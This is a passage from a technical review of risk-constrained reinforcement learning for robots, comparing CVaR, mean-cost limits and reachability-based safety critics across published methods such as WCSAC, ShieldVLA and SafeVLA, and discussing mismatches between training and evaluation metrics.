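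CVaR provides some robustness because it allows for an adversary that makes bad outcomes up to 1/α times as likely. Here, a CVaR of 2 at α = 0.1 keeps the mean within 2 for drop rates of up to 10%. A hard limit is more robust because it holds however much the probabilities change. Neither protects against outcomes that the simulator never produces, such as a dog running under the robot's wheels. A robust MDP can include such outcomes, but only if the developer thinks of them.

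The usual robust Bellman equation picks the worst model again at every step:

V(s) = c(s, a) + max over p of E_p[V(s′)].

Like nested CVaR, a worst-case constraint over 𝒫 assumes bad luck at every step and can make the robot's policy very cautious. Ying and colleagues cite this pessimism as a reason to use CVaR instead of the worst-case return against disturbances. The result depends heavily on the choice of 𝒫, because a small set can exclude real conditions and a large one may leave no policy that meets the limit.

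### Reachability: can the robot still avoid harm?

A robot driving fast towards a glass table has not yet incurred any cost, but it may already be too late to brake. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, identifies such states. It starts from a safety margin ℓ(s), for example the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance, which is negative when the robot is unsafe. The value of a state is the smallest margin on the way ahead if the robot acts as safely as possible:

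V(s) = max over π of min over t of ℓ(sₜ).

If V is negative, no policy can avoid harm from that state. *ShieldVLA* learns a discounted version of this value from experience with an update that it credits to Fisac and colleagues (2019):

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)] }.

An ordinary safety critic adds up future costs, whereas this one takes the smaller of the current safety margin and the predicted future margin. If the robot now has 0.5 metres more than the required clearance but will later have 0.1 metres less, Q is close to −0.1 when the discount factor γ is close to 1. Requiring Q to be nonnegative corresponds to a hard limit with d = 0, because even one unsafe moment makes Q negative.

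The update takes the minimum over time but averages over possible next states. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of leading to a state with value 0.5 and a 10% chance of leading to one with value −1. The average is 0.35, so the action counts as safe, although one rollout in ten ends badly. A full worst-case version would also take the minimum over next states. When the outcome depends on chance, as when a robot's mug may slip, the learned critic is closer to a limit on the average than "worst-case" implies.

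### ShieldVLA's feasibility gate

ShieldVLA uses this critic to fine-tune VLA policies. It needs a safety margin for every camera image, which a home robot does not have. A separate vision-language model therefore answers questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it. A weighted sum of the answers, calibrated against one safe-or-unsafe label per episode, gives the margin. Training then proceeds as follows:

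1. Run the policy, and store the images, actions and estimated margins.
2. Update the critic with the reachability equation.
3. For each image, compare the critic's value for the policy's average action with a threshold δ.
4. If the value is above δ, update the policy with PPO for reward alone. Otherwise ignore reward, and change the action in the direction that raises the critic's value.

This "feasibility gate" avoids penalising cost when the robot is safe. The method still limits mean cost, however. Like a Lagrange multiplier, the strength of the safety update rises when the mean cost per episode is above a set budget and falls when it is below. The gate operates only in training, so the finished robot has no mechanism to stop an unsafe action.

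*ShieldVLA* compares the method with SafeVLA on five simulated tasks, with 200 evaluation episodes each. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation.

| Task | SafeVLA mean cost | ShieldVLA mean cost | SafeVLA success | ShieldVLA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a simple car | 2.66 | 1.3 | 22% | 32% |
| Drive to a coloured ball | 14.6 | 6.9 | 34% | 54% |
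| Navigate a home | 1.82 | 1.44 | 59% | 68% |
| Fetch an object in a home | 8.98 | 5.5 | 34% | 49% |
| Reach past an obstacle with an arm | 13.4 | 3.5 | 34% | 45% |

ShieldVLA did better on both measures in every task, and three training runs per task gave similar results. Its cost also stayed lower when colours and lighting changed. The average reduction in cost is less certain, because the abstract gives 57% but the figures in the table average 47%. The difference comes from the car task, where the text describes ShieldVLA's cost as zero but the results list 1.3.

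Two further experiments help explain the gains. On the coloured-ball task, using the same critic as an ordinary penalty gave a mean cost of 7.8 and 33% success. SafeVLA's mean cost was 14.6, so most of the reduction did not depend on the gate, which mainly improved success. Replacing the image scores with simple collision labels lowered the mean cost on that task further, to 2.8, but success dropped to 31% because the robot got no signal until it collided and the gate then became too cautious.

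Errors in the critic affect safety directly, because if it overrates a dangerous state, the gate removes cost from consideration there. The critic can learn the boundary of the safe region only where the robot has been, so very rare hazards are a problem here as well. Image scores from a small vision-language model were no better than chance at separating safe from unsafe images just before contact. Even with exact distances in place of image scores, the car had a mean cost of 1.13, so better labels alone would not have made it safe.

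The results include only the mean cost, but the success rates limit what the tail cost could be. In the home navigation task, at least 68% of ShieldVLA's episodes had no cost, so the mean of 1.44 came from at most 32% of episodes. Those episodes had an average cost of at least 4.5, which puts the CVaR at α = 0.1 between 4.5 and 14.4. The same calculation for SafeVLA gives a range of 4.4 to 18.2. ShieldVLA has the lower mean, but either policy could have the lower CVaR.

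## When do the CVaR used in training and the CVaR used in evaluation measure the same thing?

Tetteh and Fleming call the CVaR used in training and the CVaR used in evaluation "related but not interchangeable". A CVaR depends on which costs make up the distribution and on how large a tail it averages, and training and evaluation often differ in both. So a developer can train a robot to a CVaR limit of 5 and a buyer can measure a CVaR of 15 without either making a mistake.

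### Tail fraction

The simplest mismatch is in α. Yang and colleagues trained WCSAC at three tail fractions in their fixed layout, with a cost limit of 15, and scored each version at all three:

| α in training | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.9 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

Every version is within the limit at the α used to train it, but only the last is within it at α = 0.1. A developer who trained at α = 0.5 could truthfully report a CVaR of 3.6, while a buyer who scores the worst 10% would get 17.9 for the same version.

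Inconsistent notation makes a mismatch between the two harder to notice. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, which introduces the VIA method, uses α = 0.9 to mean the worst 10% of episodes, whereas WCSAC uses it to mean the worst 90%. McCarthy and colleagues use α for the share of worst outcomes included in one formula and for the share left out in another. The two readings agree at 0.5, but at 0.05 one averages the worst 5% of outcomes and the other the worst 95%, which gives nearly the overall mean. Their results fit the first reading, because policies trained at 0.25 had lower costs than those trained at 0.5.

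### What counts as the cost of an episode

Discounting can change which episodes belong to the tail. With γ = 0.99, a violation at the first step of a 1,000-step episode adds 1 to the discounted cost, while 100 violations in the last 100 steps add less than 0.01 in total. An episode with one early violation therefore ranks as worse than an episode that ends in 100 violations.

Converting the limit does not solve this, because the conversion of 15 to about 1.5 for WCSAC assumes that violations are evenly spread. Fifteen violations in the first 15 steps have a discounted cost of 14, about nine times the converted limit, while 15 in the last 15 steps have a discounted cost of almost zero.

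Some safety critics do not add up violations. Tetteh and Fleming tested one whose training target is the larger of the current violation (0 or 1) and the discounted value of the next state. This critic estimates whether a violation is coming and how soon, so an episode with one violation can have the same value as an episode with 200. The critic in *ShieldVLA* predicts the smallest safety margin, which depends on the depth of the worst violation but not on the number of violations.

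Tetteh and Fleming scored their policies on the sum of violations, and none of the policies trained with the maximum-based critic met the tail limit. The mismatch between maximum and sum may not explain this failure, since methods that trained on sums also failed on the same task.

### From each state or over the whole episode

WCSAC defines safety as a limit on the CVaR of future cost at every step, without nesting one CVaR inside another. This seems stricter than a limit on whole episodes, because the limit at the first step already covers all the cost that follows.

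The training algorithm enforces a weaker constraint because it updates its multiplier using the average CVaR over states from the replay buffer. Most of those states come from the middle of an episode, when the robot has already incurred part of its cost. Suppose a robot commits one violation in each of ten steps. Without discounting, the remaining cost falls from 10 at the first step to 1 at the last, and averages 5.5. The policy would satisfy a limit of 6 on that average, although every episode has a total cost of 10. Kim and colleagues likewise found that averaging over states underestimated the true risk.

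Discounting weakens this effect in long episodes, because the estimate at each state depends mostly on about the next 100 steps. Late violations therefore hardly affect the estimate at the start of an episode, but they do affect the estimates for later states.

### Within one scene or across scenes

An evaluator can compute a CVaR for each scene or pool the rollouts from all scenes first. Let α be 0.5. In scene A a policy always costs 8. In scene B it costs 16 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. Four typical rollouts from each scene give:

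| | Costs | Worst half | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8 |
| Scene B | 16, 0, 0, 0 | 16, 0 | 8 |
| Both, pooled equally | 16, 8, 8, 8, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 16, 8, 8, 8 | 10 |

The policy behaves the same way in all three rows, but it meets a limit of 8 in each scene and exceeds it when the scenes are pooled. When the evaluator scores scene B alone, the worst half of B's rollouts includes one with zero cost. In the pool, another rollout from scene A takes that place, so the pooled tail contains a quarter of B's rollouts and three quarters of A's.

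A theorem that Godbout and Durand use in their analysis makes this exact for any fixed policy. Written for costs and scenes, it is

CVaR_α(C) = max over w of Σₖ pₖ wₖ CVaR_{αwₖ}(C in scene k),

where pₖ is the share of rollouts in scene k. The weights wₖ lie between 0 and 1/α, and Σₖ pₖwₖ = 1. In the example, the maximum is at a weight of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, which gives ½ · 1.5 · 8 + ½ · 0.5 · 16 = 10. Setting every weight to 1 gives the average of the scenes' own CVaRs, so the pooled CVaR can never be below that average.

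*Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?* (Acciaio and Svindland, 2013) derives the same inequality as a general property of CVaR. Acciaio and Svindland explain that mixing two distributions adds a source of risk, as if a coin toss decided which one to draw from. For the robot, this added risk comes from the choice of scene.

The formula also limits how far the pooled CVaR can exceed the CVaRs of the separate scenes. Suppose the CVaR in every scene is at most d. A scene with a weight above 1 is averaged over a tail larger than α, so its CVaR in the sum is at most d. For a scene with a weight below 1, the weight times the CVaR is at most d, because costs are never negative. Together with the cap of 1/α on the weights, this keeps the pooled CVaR to at most (2 − α)d, or 12 in the example. If scene B cost 80 with probability 0.05, its own CVaR would still be 8 and the pooled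 CVaR would be 11.6, so the bound is nearly tight. A developer who can only check scenes separately could keep the pooled CVaR within d by using a limit of d/(2 − α) in each scene, which is about 0.53d at α = 0.1.

Mean cost and VaR do not have this problem. The pooled mean equals the average of the scenes' means, which is 6 in the example. The pooled VaR never exceeds the highest scene VaR, because if the cost exceeds d in at most 10% of rollouts in every scene, it also exceeds d in at most 10% of the pooled rollouts. Acciaio and Svindland also discuss this property of VaR.

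A policy can meet a CVaR limit pooled across scenes and still exceed it in one of them. If a policy always has a cost of 20 in one of 20 equally likely homes and zero in the others, the pooled CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10, while the CVaR in that home is 20.

The same arithmetic applies to separately trained copies of a policy. Tetteh and Fleming compute a CVaR for each copy and average the results, while Yang and colleagues pool the rollouts of three copies. The pooled CVaR is at least as high as the average. For SAC with a multiplier, the pooled CVaR was 141.8. If one faulty copy produced all 30 worst runs, the average could have been as low as about 47.

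### How the robot chooses its actions in the test

Methods based on SAC sample actions during training. Tetteh and Fleming then test the policy with its deterministic mean action, as do Keswani and colleagues. This removes one source of randomness and can change the measured CVaR. In the mug example, the careful–reckless mixture has a CVaR of 20 at α = 0.1 when the behaviour is sampled. A test that always selected the more probable behaviour would produce only careful rollouts and a CVaR of 0.

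Removing randomness from action selection can also make a policy worse. In one run with a simulated ant, Tetteh and Fleming logged a return of 2,715 during training, but the final deterministic policy scored −628. The figures come from different points in training, so the change in action selection may not explain the whole drop. For a buyer, the relevant test has the robot select actions as it will in use.

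Training also tends to rely on a critic's estimate of the CVaR, which contains errors, while evaluation uses realised costs. SL-SAC's multiplier uses realised costs, but they come from slightly older versions of the policy that sampled their actions, so they are not the costs of the policy that Keswani and colleagues tested.

### Four published methods

| Method | Used in training | Reported after training |
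|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | Gaussian estimate of the CVaR of discounted cost from each state | CVaR of undiscounted cost over 300 pooled episodes in one layout |
| VIA | Stated constraint: CVaR of undiscounted episode cost. Multiplier update: VaR plus mean cost | Success, collisions and mean cost on ten fixed start–goal pairs |
| ORAC | Quantile estimate of the CVaR of discounted cost, α = 0.5 or 0.25 | CVaR of episode cost at both values of α |
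| OQ-SAC | Fixed penalty on the CVaR of discounted cost, α = 0.25 | CVaR of undiscounted episode cost, α = 0.1 |

WCSAC trained at α = 0.5 had a CVaR of 3.6 in testing, about a quarter of the limit. It also earned much less reward than plain SAC, 0.19 compared with 0.97. If training had constrained the same CVaR that the test measured, the multiplier should have fallen, allowing the policy to accept more cost in return for more reward. The Gaussian formula may be partly responsible, since at α = 0.5 it overestimates the CVaR when costs are rare and large. With three training runs, ordinary optimisation failures could also explain the gap. WCSAC trained at α = 0.1 came close to the limit, at 14.3, but several errors may have cancelled out there.

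**VIA.** The stated constraint is the one a buyer would want, a CVaR of at most 10 for undiscounted cost in the worst 10% of episodes. But the multiplier rises when the VaR plus the mean cost exceeds the limit, and that sum is not the CVaR. For policies A and B from the mug example, the two measures give opposite rankings:

| | VaR + mean | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3 + 2 = 5 | 15 |
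| Policy B | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4.5 |

Under a limit of 6, this update would relax the penalty on policy A and increase it on policy B. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* justifies the rule on the grounds that the critic is unreliable on data from older policies. But the CVaR could have been estimated directly from the realised episode costs, as Chow and colleagues did, by dividing the mean excess over the VaR by the tail fraction and adding the result to the VaR.

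VIA's reported mean cost was 1.52. With that mean, its CVaR could be as high as 15.2, so the results do not establish that the policy met its limit of 10. RCPO, a competing method that constrains expected cost, had a lower mean of 1.17. VIA scored higher on a separate check of whether small sensor errors could lead to a collision in the next control step (99.1% of states passed, compared with 97.4%), but that check does not measure the tail of the episode cost.

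ORAC is the closest to a matched case, because McCarthy and colleagues report the CVaR at the α used in training. They also report it at the other α, which shows the effect of a mismatch in α alone. In the goal task, with a limit of 10, the policy trained at α = 0.5 had a CVaR of 8.9 at that level and 12.4 at α = 0.25. Training at α = 0.25 lowered the CVaR at α = 0.25 to 10.0. In the button task, the same change lowered it only from 13.2 to 12.7. The reduction in the goal task is about as large as the variation between training runs, and the reduction in the button task is much smaller than that variation. Training also uses the discounted cost, while the test uses the episode cost.

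Tetteh and Fleming keep OQ-SAC's multiplier fixed for each task, so training never compares the cost with their limit of 25. The method also trains on a larger tail than the test uses. It still met the limit in every training run on three of four running tasks, with average CVaRs of 1.0 or less, so a policy can pass a tail test without training on the same measure. On the four navigation tasks, the average CVaRs were above the limit, ranging from 204 to 468.

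### What a paper needs to state

Training and test measures match when one description fits both, for example "the mean undiscounted number of violations in the worst 10% of whole episodes, pooled over equally frequent scenes, with sampled actions". The estimates may still differ, because one may come from a critic and the other from test rollouts. To let readers check the match, a paper has to give these details for training and again for the test:

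- the tail fraction, in words, as a share of the worst episodes
- whether the cost is a sum or the deepest violation, with the discount factor and the maximum episode length
- whether the CVaR covers whole episodes or future cost from each state, and in the second case whether the limit applies to every state or to an average
- which scenes occur and how often, and whether the CVaR is computed before or after pooling scenes and training runs
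- whether the policy samples its actions
- whether the CVaR comes from a critic or from realised costs, how many episodes it rests on, and which quantity updates the multiplier
- the cost limit, with the formula for any conversion between discounted and undiscounted cost.

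## How do policies trained on expected cost score on tail metrics?

A policy trained to limit its mean cost can score well or badly on CVaR. In the tests below, CVaR at α = 0.1 ranges from less than a tenth of the cost limit to 18 times the limit.

### The WCSAC test

The oldest and starkest result comes from a 2021 test by Yang and colleagues, which used a fixed layout and a cost limit of 15. Each CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average cost of the worst 30 of 300 runs, pooled from three trained copies of the policy. The last column below is α · CVaR divided by the mean.

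| Policy | Trained to limit | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Share of total cost in the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | nothing | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 | 26% |
| CPO | mean | 0.84 | 16.3 | 58.3 | 36% |
| SAC with a multiplier | mean | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 | 99% |
| WCSAC | CVaR, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 75% |
| WCSAC | CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 99% |
| WCSAC | CVaR, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 | about 100% |

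The most cautious policy has the highest share in the last column because nearly all its runs have zero cost. Its worst 30 runs have a total cost of 429, compared with 4,254 for SAC with a multiplier, so a high share does not by itself indicate danger.

The CVaR at α = 0.5, which was 42.8 for plain SAC and 28.6 for SAC with a multiplier, makes it possible to work out what the other runs cost:

| Average cost | SAC | SAC with a multiplier |
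|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% of runs | 56.5 | 141.8 |
| Next 40% | 39.4 | 0.3 |
| Remaining 50% | 0.6 | 0 |

Plain SAC took the shortest path to the goal, and by these figures that path led through a hazard in roughly half of its runs. The multiplier removed nearly all of these crossings, but the constrained policy's worst runs had much higher costs than a typical crossing. Each unit of cost is one step inside a hazard, so a cost of 142 looks more like a robot getting stuck than one taking a shortcut. Yang and colleagues saw robots get stuck in hazards early in training, but they don't say what happened in these runs. They also don't break the results down by copy, so one badly trained copy may still explain the high costs.

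CPO slightly exceeded its limit on mean cost and SAC with a Lagrange multiplier met it, yet CPO's CVaR was less than half of SAC's. Both policies had the same training goal, so the goal alone doesn't explain SAC's CVaR of 141.8.

The version of WCSAC trained at α = 0.9 supports the same conclusion. A CVaR limit at that level is almost a limit on the mean, because any policy with a mean cost of 13.5 or less satisfies it. This version still had a CVaR of 31.4 at α = 0.1 and earned twice the reward of SAC with a multiplier. WCSAC's Gaussian formula may be partly responsible. At α = 0.9 it adds 0.195 standard deviations to the mean, and the costs of SAC with a multiplier had a standard deviation of at least 42. Ignoring discounting, the formula would therefore estimate that policy's CVaR at 22 or more, but the actual value was 15.9. An inaccurate formula could have reduced the highest costs here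 simply by penalising spread. With three copies of each policy, chance could also explain much of the gap.

The version trained at α = 0.1 earned the least reward of the trained policies, but it still reached the goal. The robot lost 0.2 points per step, so a wide detour around the hazard was enough to make its total reward negative.

### SafeVLA's light tail

Zhang and colleagues also trained on mean cost, and their household robot had no comparable tail. No test rollout in their cost distribution had a cost above 10, and the highest cost was 1/35 of the highest for FLaRe. But FLaRe had no safety constraint, so this ratio compares safety training with none. It doesn't show how a CVaR constraint would have performed, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

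The test sets contained 200 object-finding tasks, 171 pick-up tasks and 172 fetching tasks, in houses not used for training. The paper does not specify which of these the cost distribution covers, but object finding is the most likely. The p-value that Zhang and colleagues report for the correlation between cost and success implies a sample of about 189 rollouts, which is too many for either of the other test sets. Fetching also had a mean cost of 8.1, so if no fetching rollout had cost more than 10, over 60% would have had to cost more than 5.

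For object finding, the mean cost was 1.85, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 was between 1.85 and 10. The mean was below its limit of 2.32, but the CVaR may or may not have been. If none of 200 rollouts costs more than 10, up to 1.5% of rollouts could still exceed that cost, at 95% confidence. For fetching, the CVaR could be as high as 81 given the mean, so the tail may be much heavier than the headline result suggests.

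The constrained policy's light tail may be partly explained by how the robot behaves when it fails. FLaRe's costs were higher in failed tasks (the correlation between cost and success was −0.39), while the correlation for the constrained policy was weaker, at −0.18. Zhang and colleagues treat the weaker correlation as no correlation because its p-value of 0.014 is above their 1% threshold, though it is below the common 5% threshold. They also tested both robots with unfamiliar goals and instructions, and almost every attempt failed. FLaRe's mean cost rose to 71.7, while the constrained policy's was 2.2. The constrained robot often searched for a while and then largely stopped moving, which would keep it from repeatedly hitting a door, for example, until the episode timed out after 600 steps.

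### Newer tests of mean-limited policies

Tetteh and Fleming measured tail costs for five standard algorithms that limit mean cost. Three are versions of SAC, PPO and TRPO (an older trust-region method) with an added multiplier. The others are CPO and FOCOPS, which simplifies CPO's update. A simulated robot had to reach goals or press buttons among hazards, with a cost limit of 25. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained copy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the results across copies.

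| Task | Algorithm | Copies | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 1 | TRPO with a multiplier | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 2.3 |
| Goal, level 1 | SAC with a multiplier | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 2.4 |
| Goal, level 1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 2.6 |
| Goal, level 1 | PPO with a multiplier | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 4.2 |
| Goal, level 1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 7.3 |
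| Goal, level 2 | TRPO with a multiplier | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 4.0 |
| Goal, level 2 | SAC with a multiplier | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 8.9 |
| Button, level 1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 2.9 |
| Button, level 1 | TRPO with a multiplier | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 4.5 |

In eight of the nine rows, the policy's mean cost also exceeded its limit, so the high CVaR is partly due to training that didn't achieve its goal. Meeting the limit on the mean might still have left a high CVaR. If SAC with a multiplier had reduced every cost on the first task by the same proportion, enough to bring the mean down to 25, its CVaR would have been about 60.

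Only CPO on the first goal task met the limit on mean cost. Even there, its CVaR was 5.6 times the limit, and it earned about a ninth of the reward of the best policies.

On this task, the CVaR of the tail-aware methods that Tetteh and Fleming tried stayed above about 130, even as reward approached zero. SAC and TRPO with ordinary multipliers had lower CVaRs and rewards of about 25. The methods differ in more than their treatment of risk, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that training with a limit on mean cost can produce lower tail costs than tail-aware training.

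In the Guarded Maze, McCarthy and colleagues found that SAC with a limit on mean cost always took the path with the high tail cost, while ORAC usually or always avoided it.

### Changing only the tail fraction

A fairer test compares one algorithm at different values of α. Kim and Oh tested off-policy TRC with a limit on CVaR (α = 0.125) and with a limit on mean cost (α = 1). They found fewer violations with the CVaR limit in three of five simulated tasks.

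One of those three tasks used a running robot called the half-cheetah. On this task, however, the mean-limited version scored higher on reward relative to violations, and the CVaR constraint made learning harder. Even an algorithm with no safety constraint eventually had almost no violations, which Kim and Oh attribute to the robot's stable dynamics. A CVaR constraint can therefore do little to reduce tail cost in such a task.

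Keswani and colleagues trained SL-SAC with α at 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Smaller values, which make the CVaR limit stricter, also lowered the average cost during training, while at α = 1 the cost often stayed near the limit or exceeded it. Reward stayed competitive at every setting. Neither this comparison nor Kim and Oh's includes the CVaR of the finished policies.

### Tail results hidden in mean costs

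Policies can sometimes be compared on tail cost even when a paper reports only means. Because CVaR at α = 0.1 lies between the mean and ten times the mean, a policy whose mean cost is more than ten times another's also has the higher CVaR.

Keswani and colleagues' main results, which also cover four mean-limited methods, include a few such gaps:

- **Humanoid with a speed limit.** The mean-limited policies had mean costs between 0.16 and 0.30, so their CVaRs were at most 3. WCSAC's mean was 7.2, so its CVaR was at least that. The mean-limited policies also earned over 5,100 points, compared with 2,995 for WCSAC.
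- **Half-cheetah with a speed limit.** WCSAC and SL-SAC had no cost at all, so their CVaRs were zero. The mean-limited policies had mean costs of 7 to 45, and their CVaRs were at least as high.

These comparisons hold for the test rollouts but may not hold for the policies' true cost distributions. Across all ten tasks, mean cost exceeded the limit of 25 in 14 of 40 cases for the mean-limited methods, in one of ten for WCSAC and in none for SL-SAC. Training on CVaR may therefore be a good way to meet a mean limit, perhaps because it leaves a margin for error.

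Collision rates also give partial information about the tail. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* counts a cost of 1 for each step too close to an obstacle, and a collision ends the episode. An episode that ends in a collision may therefore have a low total cost, because the cost stops accumulating.

| Method | Trained to limit | Mean cost | Episodes with a collision |
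|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | CVaR | 1.52 | 1.7% |
| RCPO | mean | 1.17 | 4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 1.79 | 12% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 3.22 | 24% |
| SAC with a multiplier | mean | 3.52 | 36% |

RCPO had fewer collisions than two of the three CVaR methods, and SAC with a multiplier had the most. The difference between the collision rates of VIA and RCPO is smaller than the reported variation in either rate. These results come from only ten start–goal pairs, but they give no reason to assume that including a CVaR in the objective makes a method crash less often.

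### Frequent violations and severe violations

The ranking of policies can also change when the score takes account of how severe violations are. Fan and colleagues tested nine VLA policies on kitchen tasks, with 900 rollouts each. Four of them faced the same starting conditions:

| Policy | Successful but unsafe rollouts | All unsafe rollouts | Violation Severity Index | Average severity of an unsafe rollout |
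|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 12.3% | 55.9% | 0.318 | 0.57 |
| π0.5 | 19.8% | 48.8% | 0.195 | 0.40 |
| RLDX-1 | 24.0% | 46.9% | 0.222 | 0.47 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 26.3% | 59.3% | 0.268 | 0.45 |

π0 had the fewest successful but unsafe rollouts of all nine policies and the worst severity index. Part of this reversal comes from how often the policies succeed. π0 completed only 32% of its tasks, so it had few successes that could be unsafe. But the ranking also changes when all unsafe rollouts count. GR00T-N1.5 broke a safety rule more often than π0, while π0 had the higher severity index. RLDX-1 broke a rule least often, but π0.5 had the lowest index.

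The tabletop tests produced a similar result. OpenVLA-7B had the lowest rate of successful but unsafe rollouts among 18 policies but the third-worst severity index. Cosmos-Policy-2B had almost the same share of unsafe rollouts (22.9%, compared with 22.6%) and a lower severity index (0.147, compared with 0.174).

This index is the mean severity over episodes, not a CVaR, and severity ranges from 0 for a safe rollout to a maximum of 1. A CVaR of the same severities at α = 0.1 would be between 0.57 and 1 for π0 and between 0.40 and 1 for π0.5, so either policy could have the worse tail. For contact force, severity reaches 1 at 400 newtons, twice the safety limit, so a much harder blow gets the same score.

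The ranking of policies by violation frequency also depends on what counts as a violation. When Fan and colleagues raised the contact limit from 200 to 500 newtons, the safest policy changed in all five groups of tasks, counting a new tie for first place as a change. Counting only violations above a higher threshold is closer to a tail metric because it leaves out the milder ones.

Most of these policies learned by imitation, and none had a limit on mean safety cost, so their rankings can't show how such a limit affects the severity of violations. A small training experiment by Fan and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They collected 1,600 rollouts from π0.5 and formed 607 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe success from the same starting state. They then trained the policy to prefer the safe one, using labels that recorded whether a violation occurred but not how severe it was.

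On 200 test episodes with new starting states, the share of unsafe rollouts fell from 15% to an average of 9.2% over three training runs, and the severity index fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The average severity of an unsafe rollout fell only from about 0.71 to 0.65, so training on frequency reduced the severity index mainly by making violations rarer.

### When a mean limit produces a thin tail

A simple model explains much of this variation. Suppose a share p of rollouts goes wrong, each with a cost of m, and the rest cost nothing. The mean is pm. The CVaR is m if p is at least α, and pm/α if p is smaller. With α = 0.1:

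| Share that goes wrong | Cost of each | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 40% | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 5 |

A developer starting from the policy in the top row can meet a mean limit of 5 by making failures either a quarter as frequent or a quarter as severe. Making them less frequent leaves the CVaR at 50, while making them less severe lowers it to 12.5. Reducing the frequency of failures lowers the CVaR only once they occur in fewer than 10% of rollouts.

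A limit on mean cost tends to produce a thin tail when training makes each failure milder. This probably helped SafeVLA's robot, which often stopped moving when it could not complete a task. The tail is also thin when safe behaviour earns nearly as much reward as unsafe behaviour, because training can then make failures very rare. The humanoid with a speed limit could run well without breaking it. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, a stricter limit on the mean was enough to bring the running robots' CVaR within the limit.

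The cost tail tends to stay heavy when a risky shortcut earns high reward or when a robot that enters a hazard has trouble getting out. Training can then meet the limit on mean cost by making bad runs rarer without lowering their cost. In Yang and colleagues' test, SAC with a multiplier fits this pattern, whether its worst runs came from one faulty copy or from all three.

A developer can rarely tell from the mean cost alone whether a policy's CVaR is within the limit d. A mean below αd guarantees that it is, and a mean above d rules it out. Between those values the developer has to measure the tail, because the CVaR in Yang and colleagues' and Tetteh and Fleming's tests ranged from 2.3 times the mean to almost the maximum of ten times.

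## Is it unfair to judge a policy trained on mean cost by a tail metric?

If a robot meets its limit on mean cost, its developer can object to a bad CVaR score because training never tried to control the tail. This objection is reasonable when researchers use the score to compare training algorithms, although setting a stricter mean limit can largely address it. The objection is much weaker when someone is deciding whether to allow the robot into a home.

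### Scores announced too late

The argument for unfairness is clearest in forecasting. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates three people who forecast a volatile asset price every day. The statistician knows the process that generates the price and forecasts the price's expected value. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The table gives their average errors over 100,000 days, where relative error is the error divided by the forecast.

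| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the score beforehand | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The statistician loses to the pessimist on absolute error and to the optimist on relative error, despite knowing far more. The expected value is the best forecast only under squared error. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median, which here is 0.455 times the expected value. If told the score in advance, the statistician would have won on all three measures with the same knowledge. Gneiting concludes that evaluators have to announce the score or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a quantile. If a competition uses several scores with different best forecasts, entrants should be free to submit a separate forecast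 for each.

On this view, SAC with a multiplier did not fail in Yang and colleagues' test, because it met its limit of 15 on mean cost, even though its CVaR was 141.8. The same algorithm with a lower limit might have had a much lower CVaR, just as the statistician did better with a different forecast.

The analogy is imperfect because a forecast in Gneiting's simulation doesn't change the price, whereas a policy causes the costs that the evaluator counts. The forecasters also couldn't know which score to expect, while a robot's developer usually chooses the training objective and can find out who will be near the robot.

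The objection also applies only to policies that meet the mean-cost limit they were trained under. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC with a multiplier on four running tasks, with a limit of 25 on mean cost. On two of the tasks, the policies had mean costs of 308 and 70, and CVaRs of 597 and 97. Those policies failed on the measure they were trained for, so their failure does not result from the choice of a tail metric.

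### The people near the robot

People near a robot are exposed to its worst runs whatever its training objective was. Yang and colleagues similarly call it hazardous to constrain expected cost without considering the tail. Suppose two developers train policies that behave identically, one by limiting mean cost and the other by limiting CVaR. The two robots are equally dangerous, and it would be hard to justify a more lenient safety test for the first.

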